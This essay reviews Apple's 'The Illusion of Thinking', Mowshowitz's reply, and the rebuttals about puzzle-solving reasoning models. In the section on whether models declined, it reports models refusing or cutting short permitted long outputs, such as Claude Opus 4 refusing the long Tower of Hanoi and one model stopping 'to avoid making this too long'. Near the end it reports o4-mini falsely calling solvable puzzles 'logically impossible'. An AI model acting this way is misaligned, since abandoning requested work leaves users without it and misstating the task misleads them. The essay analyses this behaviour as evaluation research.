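# Does Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" show that reasoning models cannot reason? Zvi Mowshowitz's reply

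## What Apple tested and reported in June 2025

In June 2025, six researchers working at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI language models cope with logic puzzles as the puzzles get bigger. They tested several leading models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, and on each puzzle accuracy fell to about zero once the puzzle was large enough. Many readers took this as proof that the models do not reason, and the story soon reached *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disagreed, arguing in "Give Me a Reason(ing Model)" that failing to carry out a task in one test does not show an inability to reason.

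The dispute concerns reasoning models, a kind of language model. All language models write text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a piece of one. A standard model begins its answer at once, while a reasoning model first writes a long intermediate text in which it tries out approaches and checks them. OpenAI's o1 started the trend in 2024, and many later models write a special marker to end the reasoning before they answer, as *AlphaOne* (2025) describes. Developers train models to reason this way by giving them problems in mathematics and code, checking the answers with a program, and rewarding the correct ones, which encourages long chains of reasoning according to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). Apple calls these models "large reasoning models", or LRMs. The intermediate text, which companies call "thinking", counts towards the output limit, the largest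 number of tokens a model may produce in one reply.

Reasoning models are usually tested on mathematics and programming problems. Shojaee and colleagues objected that these problems may have been in the training data, in which case a good score partly measures memory. They also objected that such tests can't be made slightly harder while everything else stays the same.

In a preliminary experiment, "The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with standard models at equal token budgets, counting a problem as solved if any one of several attempts was right. The two kinds of model scored about the same on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. The reasoning models led on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and led by more on the 2025 exam. It was unclear from the scores why the lead grew. The newer exam may have been harder and called for more reasoning, or the older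 questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models did worse, which hints at a leak.

With puzzles, the experimenter can increase difficulty by one disk or one block at a time, the solver needs only the rules in the prompt, and a program can check every move. Puzzles are much less convincing as a way to avoid contamination. Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, asks why anyone worried about contaminated tests would choose famous puzzles whose solutions are certainly in the training data.

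### The four puzzles

Each puzzle has a size, N, which "The Illusion of Thinking" calls its complexity. Lawrence Chan (2025) points out in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* that N is the number of objects in the puzzle, not complexity in the computer science sense.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the right peg. Only one disk may move at a time, it must come from the top of its stack, and it may never land on a smaller disk. The prompt included a solution for three disks, which takes seven moves:

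1. Small disk, left to right.
2. Medium disk, left to middle.
3. Small disk, right to middle.
4. Large disk, left to right.
5. Small disk, middle to left.
6. Medium disk, middle to right.
7. Small disk, left to right.

With three disks, the first three moves get the two smaller disks out of the way, the fourth moves the largest disk, and the last three put the smaller ones back on top of it. The same method works for any stack of N disks. The top N − 1 disks are moved aside, then the largest is moved, then the N − 1 disks are moved onto it. If T(N) is the number of moves, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move, T(N) = 2^N − 1. Someone who knows the procedure never has to search for a move, and each extra disk only makes the list of moves about twice as long.

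Checker Jumping starts with N red checkers on the left of a row, N blue ones on the right, and one empty space between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty space next to it or by jumping into the space over a single checker of the other colour. With one checker of each colour, red slides, blue jumps over it, and red slides again.

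River Crossing is an old puzzle, better known as the jealous husbands problem. N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a small boat that cannot travel empty. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three actor-agent pairs and three people when there were more. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that this made the cases with six or more pairs impossible to solve.

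Blocks World starts with lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty third position. The player can move only the top block of a stack and must combine all the blocks into one stack, alternating between blocks from the original two. With four blocks, the stacks A-B and C-D must become D-B-C-A, reading from the bottom.

| Puzzle | What N counts | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 (31 for N = 5; 255 for N = 8; 1,023 for N = 10) |
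| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 (15 for N = 3; 24 for N = 4) |
| River Crossing | actor-agent pairs | roughly proportional to N (11 for N = 3) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to N |

The critics responded to the June version, which used Tower of Hanoi puzzles with one to 20 disks. Solving the 20-disk puzzle takes more than a million moves. Shojaee and colleagues later published the paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a revised version stops at 12 disks.

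### Models and scoring

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared two pairs of models. The first was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning text on and off. The second was R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and V3, the standard model that shares its base. Both companies let outsiders read the reasoning text. OpenAI does not, so Apple could check o3-mini's answers and count its reasoning tokens, but not study the reasoning itself. Some comparisons also included a smaller reasoning model derived from R1.

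The researchers analysed 25 replies from each model for every puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per reply. Each prompt stated the rules, showed an example and asked for the complete list of moves. Software extracted the list and ran it through a simulator move by move. For Tower of Hanoi, the simulator checked that the pegs existed, that the starting peg was not empty, that the named disk was on top, and that the move would not place it on a smaller disk. The list did not have to be the shortest possible, but a single illegal move made the whole reply a failure.

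This scoring mixes planning, which is working out the steps that solve the problem, with execution, which is carrying out known steps without a mistake. A model that gets 1,022 of the 1,023 moves in the ten-disk puzzle right scores zero, the same as a model that can't work out how to solve it.

### Results

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest puzzles both scored zero, though the reasoning models reached somewhat larger sizes before this complete failure, which Apple calls "collapse."

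Shojaee and colleagues published most of the accuracy results as curves, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had to estimate success rates from the plots to compare them with their own results. They place the sharp decline on Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* puts accuracy at under 80 percent with seven disks and close to zero with eight.

If those rough figures are about right, the drop is too steep for a constant error rate to explain. Suppose a model's per-step accuracy, its chance of getting any single move right, stays constant and is high enough to solve the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, 80 percent of the time. It should then solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 64 percent of the time. If it scores near zero instead, it must either have become much more error-prone on the longer puzzle or have stopped working through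 the moves, and the accuracy score doesn't show which.

As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote more reasoning tokens before answering, up to about the size at which their accuracy collapsed. On larger puzzles they wrote fewer, although they were nowhere near the output limit. "The Illusion of Thinking" calls this counterintuitive and interprets it as a sign of an inherent limit on how far extra computation can help such models. But token counts don't show why the models wrote less. They may have been unable to continue, or they may have switched to another approach.

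"The Illusion of Thinking" reports that where correct solutions appeared in Claude's intermediate text varied with the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On moderate puzzles, it explored wrong solutions first and found the correct one late. On Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks, correct solutions hardly ever appeared.

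Apple's researchers then put the recursive procedure for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt as pseudocode, so that the models only had to execute it. Performance did not improve, and it collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size, though Goedecke sees a gain of one disk in some cases in the same plots. The result surprised the researchers because finding a method should take far more computation than following one. Goedecke is not surprised, because the procedure appears many times in the training data and the prompt therefore gave the models no new information. On either reading, the models did not fail at this puzzle because they lacked the method, so the result is evidence against their ability to execute a plan but only weak evidence about their ability to make one.

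The simulator also recorded the first wrong move in each failed solution. In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, Claude's first error often came around move 100 of 1,023. In River Crossing with three pairs, it came as early as move 4 of 11, although Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves. The first error did not come steadily earlier or later as the number of disks grew. In the June version, the models sometimes failed before move 50 with 15 disks but got past move 100 with eight, and the revised text reports the same contrast between 12 disks and ten. A solver that applied one procedure consistently should not fail sooner just because the tower is taller. Reasoning models got further than standard models on average, but their results varied more, and at sizes where both scored zero the standard model occasionally lasted longer.

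The River Crossing failure is the paper's best evidence of trouble with planning, because neither tedium nor an output limit can explain a mistake at move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few worked examples with more than two pairs, so the models had little to memorise. Chan doubts this, because he found plenty of three-pair solutions online, including on Wikipedia. His simpler explanation is that River Crossing requires a search through many possible moves, while the five-disk tower needs only a fixed routine. But he also noticed that models seem to do much better on the three-pair puzzle under its familiar names than when it is about actors and agents, and that the final answer is sometimes right even though the reasoning text never reached it. This helps Apple's case, because it looks like the models are relying on memory.

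### From the scores to the conclusion

Apple's researchers measured the collapse, the shrinking reasoning text, the failure of pseudocode to help and the early errors. "The Illusion of Thinking" goes much further than these measurements in concluding that the models fail to develop generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity, and that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In the summary on Apple's website, Shojaee and colleagues refer to "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". Many readers concluded that the models cannot reason, although Goedecke observes that, apart from its title, the paper never states this outright.

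"The Illusion of Thinking" lists some limitations. Its four puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent problems that are messier or depend on knowledge of the world. Most of the experiments used commercial models whose internal workings Apple's researchers could not see. The experiments also relied on simulators to check every step, which suits puzzles with exact rules but may not be possible in less structured fields.

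"The Illusion of Thinking" does not list the assumption its conclusion most depends on, which is that a model able to reason about Tower of Hanoi would have written out all the moves correctly when asked.

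## Zvi Mowshowitz's reply: not doing a task does not show inability

In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Mowshowitz quotes a post on X by Ruben Hassid that summarised Apple's paper and already had 12 million views. Hassid wrote that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all" and only memorise patterns. He added that the models had never seen the puzzles before and had an unlimited budget. Both details are wrong, because Tower of Hanoi is a textbook puzzle and Apple capped the Claude and DeepSeek models at 64,000 tokens. The technology press was only slightly more careful. MacRumors, in *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025), wrote that the models' limitations suggest they "aren't truly reasoning at all".

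Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made a better case in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* He connected Apple's results to an argument he has made since 1998. Neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models, cope well with cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down on others. On his reading, Apple showed that reasoning models still "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", which leaves open that they reason about familiar things. He finds the Tower of Hanoi failures embarrassing, since Herbert Simon solved the puzzle with AI in 1957 and first-semester students write programs for it. More broadly, he thinks models like Claude or o3 have only a remote chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He also admits that the argument is weaker because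 many people make mistakes with eight disks too.

Mowshowitz published his reply in the second week of June 2025, within days of the paper. The reply, like much of his newsletter, is mostly other people's posts with his remarks in between. Several of its best-known objections come from the people he quotes.

### The paper and its abstract

Mowshowitz thought the experiments were fine within their limits, provided people described them accurately, but he objected to the headline conclusion drawn from them. Apple's researchers had asked the models for every move instead of an algorithm, and people then treated a failure to list the moves as an inability to reason, whether or not the models had enough tokens to finish.

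Mowshowitz also disagreed with an ally, the economist Kevin Bryan, who had called the research team good and blamed the media for how the paper was interpreted. Mowshowitz replied that the paper was to blame, because its abstract contains the same misleading story that the media picked up.

The abstract mostly supports him. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the words "crucial" and "true" from its closing phrase about the models' reasoning capabilities, but neither version says the models can't reason, so "proved" is Hassid's own word. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead researchers, went further than the abstract in a private message that Marcus published. He denied arguing that models are unintelligent because they have limits and humans don't, but he said the models' reasoning text showed a process that is "not logical and intelligent". That is close to the interpretation Bryan attributed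 to journalists.

Later that week, in his round-up *AI #120* (2025), Mowshowitz called the body of the paper "fine if unimpressive" but the interpretations, including the abstract's, "Obvious Nonsense".

### Colin Fraser's argument

For the opposing view, Mowshowitz chose a post by Colin Fraser, a sceptic about language models, which he praised as a clean version of the case. Fraser's argument runs as follows:

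1. Anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve Tower of Hanoi.
2. Apple's researchers gave the models the instructions and told them to do the steps, and the models did not do them.
3. So the models can't carry out a sequence of logical steps.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. It would follow from the first premise if the models *could not* solve the puzzle, but the second premise is only that they *did not*. Fraser needs a further premise, that a model able to solve the puzzle would have solved it when asked.

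In most of his reply, Mowshowitz argues against that missing premise. He writes that not doing something in one situation doesn't mean you can't do it in general, and that this holds especially for a model in a particular test. Someone had asked readers how tall a tower they would solve in their heads before telling the questioner to get lost. Mowshowitz answered that he would choose to stop at three disks, although he could manage more.

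Two of his points also count against the first premise. First, a model may not have enough tokens to finish. Even a solver that never makes a mistake fails if it runs out of tokens, so the premise is false unless Fraser adds "given enough space". Second, failing at one task that requires an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing, because a task usually requires several things at once. Solving the ten-disk tower requires the ability to take logical steps, and also to take 1,023 of them in a row without a mistake.

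Fraser's phrase "a sequence of logical steps" is ambiguous. If he means that the models cannot follow any such sequence, Apple's own data show he is wrong, because Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 steps. If he means that they fail once the sequence is long enough, he is right, but the same is true of people. Goedecke similarly argues that someone who manages ten steps and then gets lost has still reasoned for ten steps.

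Mowshowitz concedes that failure is "often evidence" of inability, since success would have proved ability. But he says how strong that evidence is depends on the circumstances, and he argues that the more adversarial an example is, the less evidence it provides.

How strongly a failure on one of Apple's puzzles suggests inability depends on how often a model that could solve the puzzle would fail anyway. Suppose that a model without the ability always fails, and that a model with the ability fails with probability p, because it runs out of room, gives up or makes a mistake. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by 1/p. If capable models fail nine times in ten, the odds rise by only about 11 percent. If they fail one time in ten, the odds rise tenfold. Running the test 25 times, as Apple did, adds much less evidence than it seems to if all 25 failures have the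 same cause, such as a tendency to cut long answers short.

Success does not quite prove ability either, because a model can reproduce a solution from memory. Marcus raises this concern when he warns that a model may pass an easy test, such as Hanoi with four disks, and "seduce you" into thinking that it has a general solution.

### Is it "really" reasoning?

Mowshowitz thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the models are "really reasoning". He sees no reason to care about the dispute if using a different name for what they do would end it.

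Fraser answered that the AI companies started it by calling the technique "thinking" and "reasoning" when they could have given it a plain name. He suggested "long output mode". Mowshowitz considers the companies' names the best practical description and doesn't find them grandiose. He says "long output mode" would lower expectations but make the models sound merely wordy.

The argument was still going more than a year later, when Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) revived a complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he criticised researchers for "wishful mnemonics", by which he meant giving part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and so assuming what they had to show. He advised researchers to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. In the same article Tal Linzen, who works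 on language at New York University and Google, said that an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably whether or not you call that reasoning.

Linzen's version of the question is better, and Mowshowitz could accept it without conceding anything. It also shows why renaming the technique doesn't settle the whole dispute. Even if the technique is called "long output mode", someone still has to explain why Claude failed at eight disks with the procedure in its prompt.

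### Did the models decline to do it?

Mowshowitz's distinction between "won't" and "can't" would be a debating point if nobody had seen a model give up. Several people had.

The most direct evidence in his post comes from a pseudonymous X user, "Lisan al Galib", who reran Tower of Hanoi with Apple's exact prompts. The user found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped reasoning through the puzzle above about seven disks. It described the problem and the algorithm, then wrote out a solution without considering individual steps. Token use peaked at around nine to 11 disks, and the user's explanation was that models decline to write down all the moves at that size. Lawrence Chan saw the same behaviour in Claude from nine disks up, and found that the newer Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try the long version.

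Goedecke ran some of the prompts on DeepSeek's R1. With ten disks, R1 calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, wrote that generating them all by hand was "impossible", and looked for a shortcut but never found one. On smaller towers, it wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be and then did it. Goedecke concludes that somewhere past eight or nine disks, the test stops measuring whether a model can work through the moves and starts measuring whether it can invent a way to avoid doing so.

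Bryan says reasoning models behave this way because developers train them to. If he had five minutes for a problem that needs an hour with pen and paper, he would also produce an approximation or a rule of thumb. He says developers can get better results by letting a model use more tokens, but outsiders only have access to versions that try not to overthink. He relies partly on internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave a similar explanation to Quanta Magazine in 2026. He called Apple's earlier results wrong, attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He cited no rerun of Apple's puzzles, but said it would be interesting to revisit them.

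These observations explain the falling token counts well. They explain the collapse less well, for three reasons.

Claude's accuracy had already collapsed at eight disks. Skipping the work could explain that failure if the model starts doing so above seven disks, as Lisan al Galib reports, but not if it starts at nine, as Chan reports.

Outright refusals can't explain the failures either. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies in the requested format, with a list of moves. On the eight-disk tower the first mistake usually came at around move 40 of 255, so the models were producing lists and getting them wrong. They may still have skipped the working and written the answer straight out. The answer format records each move but not where the disks are afterwards, so a model that did this would have to keep track of the pegs without notes. A model that tries the puzzle this way and fails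 has not refused, and it has shown some weakness, if only in judging when it needs notes.

Reasoning text is also imperfect evidence of why a model stopped. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30 to 60 percent of the "thinking steps" had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. R1 may have written that the task was impossible but stopped for another reason. The same doubt applies to Mirzadeh's conclusion, which he also drew from the text. And token use dropped most steeply in OpenAI's o3-mini, whose reasoning text Apple could not read.

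So for Tower of Hanoi, it is plausible that the models stopped short of a solution they could have completed, but nobody had confirmed this in June 2025. Goedecke acknowledged that we don't know whether R1 could keep going and finish the sequence. He suspected that the right prompt or some extra training would make a model persist.

Chan argued that even if language models can never write out thousands of steps without a mistake, this would not show a general inability to reason. He almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error himself, and would write a short program instead, as the models can. He also warned that for decades critics of neural networks have conceded that the systems do impressive things, found a simple setting in which the systems fail, and concluded that the impressive things were memorisation. *AI #120* recommends Chan's essay as the detailed explanation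 to send people.

### River Crossing

All of this concerns long answers, but the models also failed River Crossing with three actor-agent pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Mowshowitz's post doesn't discuss this puzzle. His follow-up quotes Chan on the larger versions, which are impossible to solve, but that doesn't explain the models' failure on the solvable three-pair version.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the post also appeared, agreed with Mowshowitz overall but was surprised that good models struggled with a puzzle on which the output limit hardly matters. The commenter had needed more than ten minutes to solve it by hand, including time lost to misreading the rules. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both more recent than the models Apple tested, each failed a couple of attempts without web access or tools. The commenter wondered whether the models were confusing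 the puzzle with similar ones that have slightly different rules. Telling Claude Sonnet to read the instructions very carefully, and not to assume it knew the puzzle, made no difference.

A couple of attempts is a tiny experiment, but the result agrees with Apple's, and Mowshowitz's reply is much weaker here. He could still say that failing in one situation doesn't show a general inability, and Chan's impression that models do better when the puzzle is about jealous husbands gives him some support. But a model that can plan well under unfamiliar constraints should not fail this puzzle often, so p, as used above, is fairly small, and the failure is real evidence of a weakness in planning. Failure on one puzzle still falls well short of showing that the models can't reason. Goedecke later added a note to his essay accepting that he had concentrated too much on Tower of Hanoi and too little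 on the games where the models failed earlier.

### Marcus's answers

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus went through the objections in circulation and found none compelling. He doesn't name Mowshowitz, but several of the objections appear in Mowshowitz's post.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, had argued that the hardest puzzles need more reasoning than fits in a model's context, the total text it can handle at once. Marcus calls this partly true and says Apple should have dealt with it, but he points out that the models already failed with eight disks, where the answer is only 255 moves long. He is right, so the output limit can't explain the whole pattern. But his point doesn't address the observation that models stop working through the moves long before they run out of tokens.

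Greenblatt had also pointed out that people make mistakes on these puzzles. Marcus agrees, but replies that we build machines to do what we can't, so we should expect a computer to run a simple algorithm without errors. That is a good reason not to trust a language model with a long calculation, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz, because it concerns reliability rather than the ability to reason. If failing at eight disks doesn't show that a person can't reason, it doesn't show that a model can't either.

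Some of the disagreement comes from this difference in aims. Simon Willison (2025), in a note on *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, wrote that he doesn't care whether language models are the road to AGI, only whether they are useful once you understand their limitations. Marcus replied that he can still criticise claims that AGI is imminent even though the models have some use. Both positions are compatible with Apple's results.

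Greenblatt had bet that models Apple didn't test, particularly o3 and o4-mini, would solve most of the puzzles that fit in their context. Marcus grants that bigger models might do better, but complains that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which problem, so a model that succeeds with six disks may fail by eight. His point about unpredictability is fair, but if the next model may well solve the puzzle, the current one's failure is poor evidence of the "fundamental barriers" that Apple's researchers suggested.

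Marcus compares the test to a mathematics exam in response to the objection that models can solve the puzzles by writing code. A teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The comparison justifies banning software, but writing out 255 moves is still a poor test of whether someone understands Tower of Hanoi. Explaining the procedure would be a better one. Marcus could fairly reply that a model may have copied the explanation from its training data, which is a reason to use a less famous puzzle.

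His most promising answer is to the complaint that Apple used only four puzzles. He says the results agree with dozens of earlier papers, and cites new work by Linzen in which models handled simple versions of a language problem but quickly lost accuracy as it became more complex. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest against a single test, because there is nearly always some reason why a capable model might have failed it. Such explanations become harder to believe as failures accumulate on tasks that have little in common. The kind of task matters, so a few more puzzles like River Crossing, with short answers and unfamiliar rules, would add much more evidence than ten more with very long answers.

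## The "Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" rebuttal and Apple's answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short paper that went viral, also raised several of the objections that Marcus dismissed. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write most of it. He posted it in June 2025 with "C. Opus" as the first author.

Lawsen says he intended the rebuttal as "obvious satire", in an account quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*. He realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about that quality. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he found going viral "kind of scary".

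The rebuttal's first version had careless mistakes. Its main formula was wrong, and its reference list gave Apple's paper the identification number of DeepSeek's R1 paper. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called it an "error-ridden joke" and complained that people were still sharing it as a real refutation. It did contain a valid objection, though. Lawsen later posted a corrected version with an appendix on the original error. Shojaee and colleagues added an appendix, "Response to Main Criticisms", to their revised paper, where they answer most of the same objections without naming the critics.

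### Output limits

Lawsen's comment tries to calculate the tallest tower whose solution fits within the output limit. The first version put the number of tokens for N disks at about 5(2^N − 1)^2. It assumed that each move takes five tokens and that the model rewrites the whole list at every step, so the length grows with the square of the number of moves. On this basis Lawsen and Claude concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 would run out of room at seven or eight disks, just where accuracy collapsed. But Apple's prompt asks for only one complete list, in the final answer. The formula also contradicts Apple's results, because it gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks, well over the 64,000-token limit, yet models often solved that puzzle.

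The corrected version assumes about ten tokens per move and a single list, or 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens in all.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

The ceiling is therefore 12 disks for Claude and R1, and 13 for o3-mini, which had a limit of 100,000 tokens. The ceiling doesn't depend much on the exact number of tokens per move. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, by three Pfizer employees (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), estimates eight tokens per move, which still puts 13 disks just over the 64,000-token limit.

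In practice the ceiling may have been a little lower, because Apple's prompt told the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their reasoning. With 12 disks, one full draft and the final answer would take about 82,000 tokens. But with eight disks, 25 copies of the list would fit within the limit.

So Lawsen is right that Claude and R1 could not have solved the June version's towers of 13 to 20 disks by listing moves. But this doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks. Khan and colleagues overlook that earlier collapse when they write that a ceiling of 13 disks matches the failure points Apple reported.

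With the ceiling corrected, Lawsen has to rely on his other argument, that models choose to stop. He quotes a model's reply from an X user's rerun of the puzzle: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Mowshowitz drew the same distinction between "won't" and "can't". Apple's researchers answer that the first wrong move comes about 15 percent of the way through the eight-disk solution, which stopping early can't explain.

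The tallest tower in the revised paper has 12 disks and takes about 41,000 tokens to write out, which leaves about 23,000 for reasoning. Khan and colleagues read Apple's plots as showing 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning on moderately hard puzzles, so the 12-disk tower barely fits within the token limit.

### Small errors over many moves

A long answer gives a model many chances to make a mistake, even when the model has enough room to write it out. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model that gets each step right 99.99 percent of the time would solve the 13-disk tower only 44 percent of the time. They complain that Apple never compared its results with this kind of baseline.

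The comparison is useful, but rare errors at each step can't account for the collapse. A model with 99.9 percent accuracy per step should still solve the eight-disk tower 77 percent of the time.

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested a narrower version of the objection, which blames the failures on randomness in how models choose words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally draws one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token. At temperature zero, R1 failed at eight disks. With ordinary sampling, it scored 18.2 percent at eight disks and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero and at 30 with sampling. The researchers conclude that sampling doesn't cause the collapse and sometimes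 delays it.

This is weak evidence, because at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same reply every time. Tower of Hanoi has one starting position for each number of disks, so the zero score at eight disks is effectively a single failed attempt, and R1 failed 82 percent of its attempts there at the higher temperature. The very large difference in Blocks World also suggests that temperature zero itself makes R1 worse, rather than only removing random errors. The most likely token can still be wrong, so the experiment doesn't rule out errors that build up over many moves.

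Such errors fit R1's two figures quite well. If the error rate is constant, a score of 18.2 percent over 255 moves implies a per-step accuracy of about 99.3 percent. The same accuracy over the 511 moves of the nine-disk tower gives about 3 percent, which Apple would call a collapse. But two figures can't establish a constant error rate, and the 18.2 percent probably comes from very few successes. It matches four successes out of 22 replies, and no number of successes out of 25 would give it.

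The appendix's results on shorter puzzles are a better answer. The models also collapsed on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, and on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. A model that got 99 percent of its moves right would solve an 11-move puzzle about nine times in ten.

### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is correct for six or more pairs. He cites Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, for the smallest boat that works: two seats for up to three pairs, three seats for four or five, and four seats for six or more. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who later reran the puzzle, give the same rule as a formula, where a puzzle with k seats and N pairs has a solution only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. Apple used the smallest workable boat for up to five pairs but kept three seats for larger puzzles.

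The reason for the limit is fairly simple. Efimova observes that when there are husbands on both banks, each of them must be with his own wife. In Apple's version, when there are agents on both banks, each agent must be with their own actor, since an actor can't stay with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too. With three seats and more than three pairs, it goes like this:

1. The agents can't all cross at once, so at some point there are agents on both banks, and everyone is then with their partner.
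2. The trip that brings agents to an empty-of-agents right bank carries at most three of them, so at most three pairs are there when it lands.
3. Someone has to bring the boat back. If agents are to stay on both banks, this must be a complete pair, and the boat has room for only one. That leaves at most two pairs on the right. Sending another pair over doesn't help, because a pair has to come back again.
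4. The trip that takes the last agents off the left bank also carries at most three. The puzzle can therefore have at most 2 + 3 = 5 pairs.

With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this works for any number of pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues now report River Crossing results only for fewer than six pairs, a change they describe as a refinement that followed "further experiments". They say "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs onwards, where the best boat has four seats, which makes the puzzle "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". They have a point about the four-seat boat, since it turns the puzzle into a routine. But their description of the correction is evasive, because they never acknowledge that the June version scored models as failing puzzles that nobody could solve.

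Lawsen also overstates his case. He writes that the models got zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but he quotes no reply in which a model did so. Such a reply would also need checking, because when Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable versions of River Crossing without tools, it repeatedly failed and sometimes answered that they were "logically impossible".

Removing the impossible cases doesn't help the models much, because they had already mostly collapsed at three pairs. Lawsen, like Chan, attributes the collapse to the search that River Crossing requires. He lists the puzzle as NP-hard, a label for problems whose difficulty is believed to grow very quickly with size. Apple's researchers reply that such labels describe how difficulty grows and mean little for small puzzles.

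Apple is right about three pairs, because that puzzle has at most 44 legal positions, few enough to draw on a sheet of paper. If all three agents are on the same bank, the actors can be arranged in eight ways, which makes 16 arrangements across the two banks. Splitting the agents adds six more, and the boat can be on either side in each. But Lawsen is also right that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The revised paper accepts this, saying that its measure of complexity is mainly for comparing sizes of the same puzzle.

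### Supplying the method and asking for code

Goedecke had objected that Apple's pseudocode for Tower of Hanoi gave the models no new information. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which needs fewer moves and which they think is less familiar. Again, giving the models the algorithm made no meaningful difference, and their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

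This is the most useful of the added experiments. The algorithm should have helped if the models had lacked only the method, and they should not have collapsed on a 24-move puzzle if the length of the answers had been the only problem. The result suggests a real weakness in following a written procedure, at least when the models have to keep track of the board themselves. The accuracy scores don't show whether the models made mistakes while trying to follow the procedure or went back to their own approach.

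Instead of asking for the moves, Lawsen asked for a function in Lua, a programming language, that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with replies of under 5,000 tokens. He admits in a footnote that the budget didn't allow enough trials for a statistically powerful sample. He also says he tested "the same models" as Apple, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in both experiments.

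More trials wouldn't have made the test much more informative. The function is a few lines long, appears in many textbooks, and is the same for three disks as for 15. A correct answer shows that a model knows the procedure, but its failure to write out 32,767 moves was no reason to doubt that. The answer doesn't show that the model could have discovered the procedure or carried it out, so Lawsen's conclusion that the code demonstrates "intact reasoning capabilities" is too strong.

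Apple's researchers make a similar point in their answer about tools. They say that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data as standard programs, so letting models use code would reveal nothing about how well they understand a problem or work through its steps. They repeat Marcus's comparison with a mathematics exam and add the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle argues that following the rules doesn't amount to understanding.

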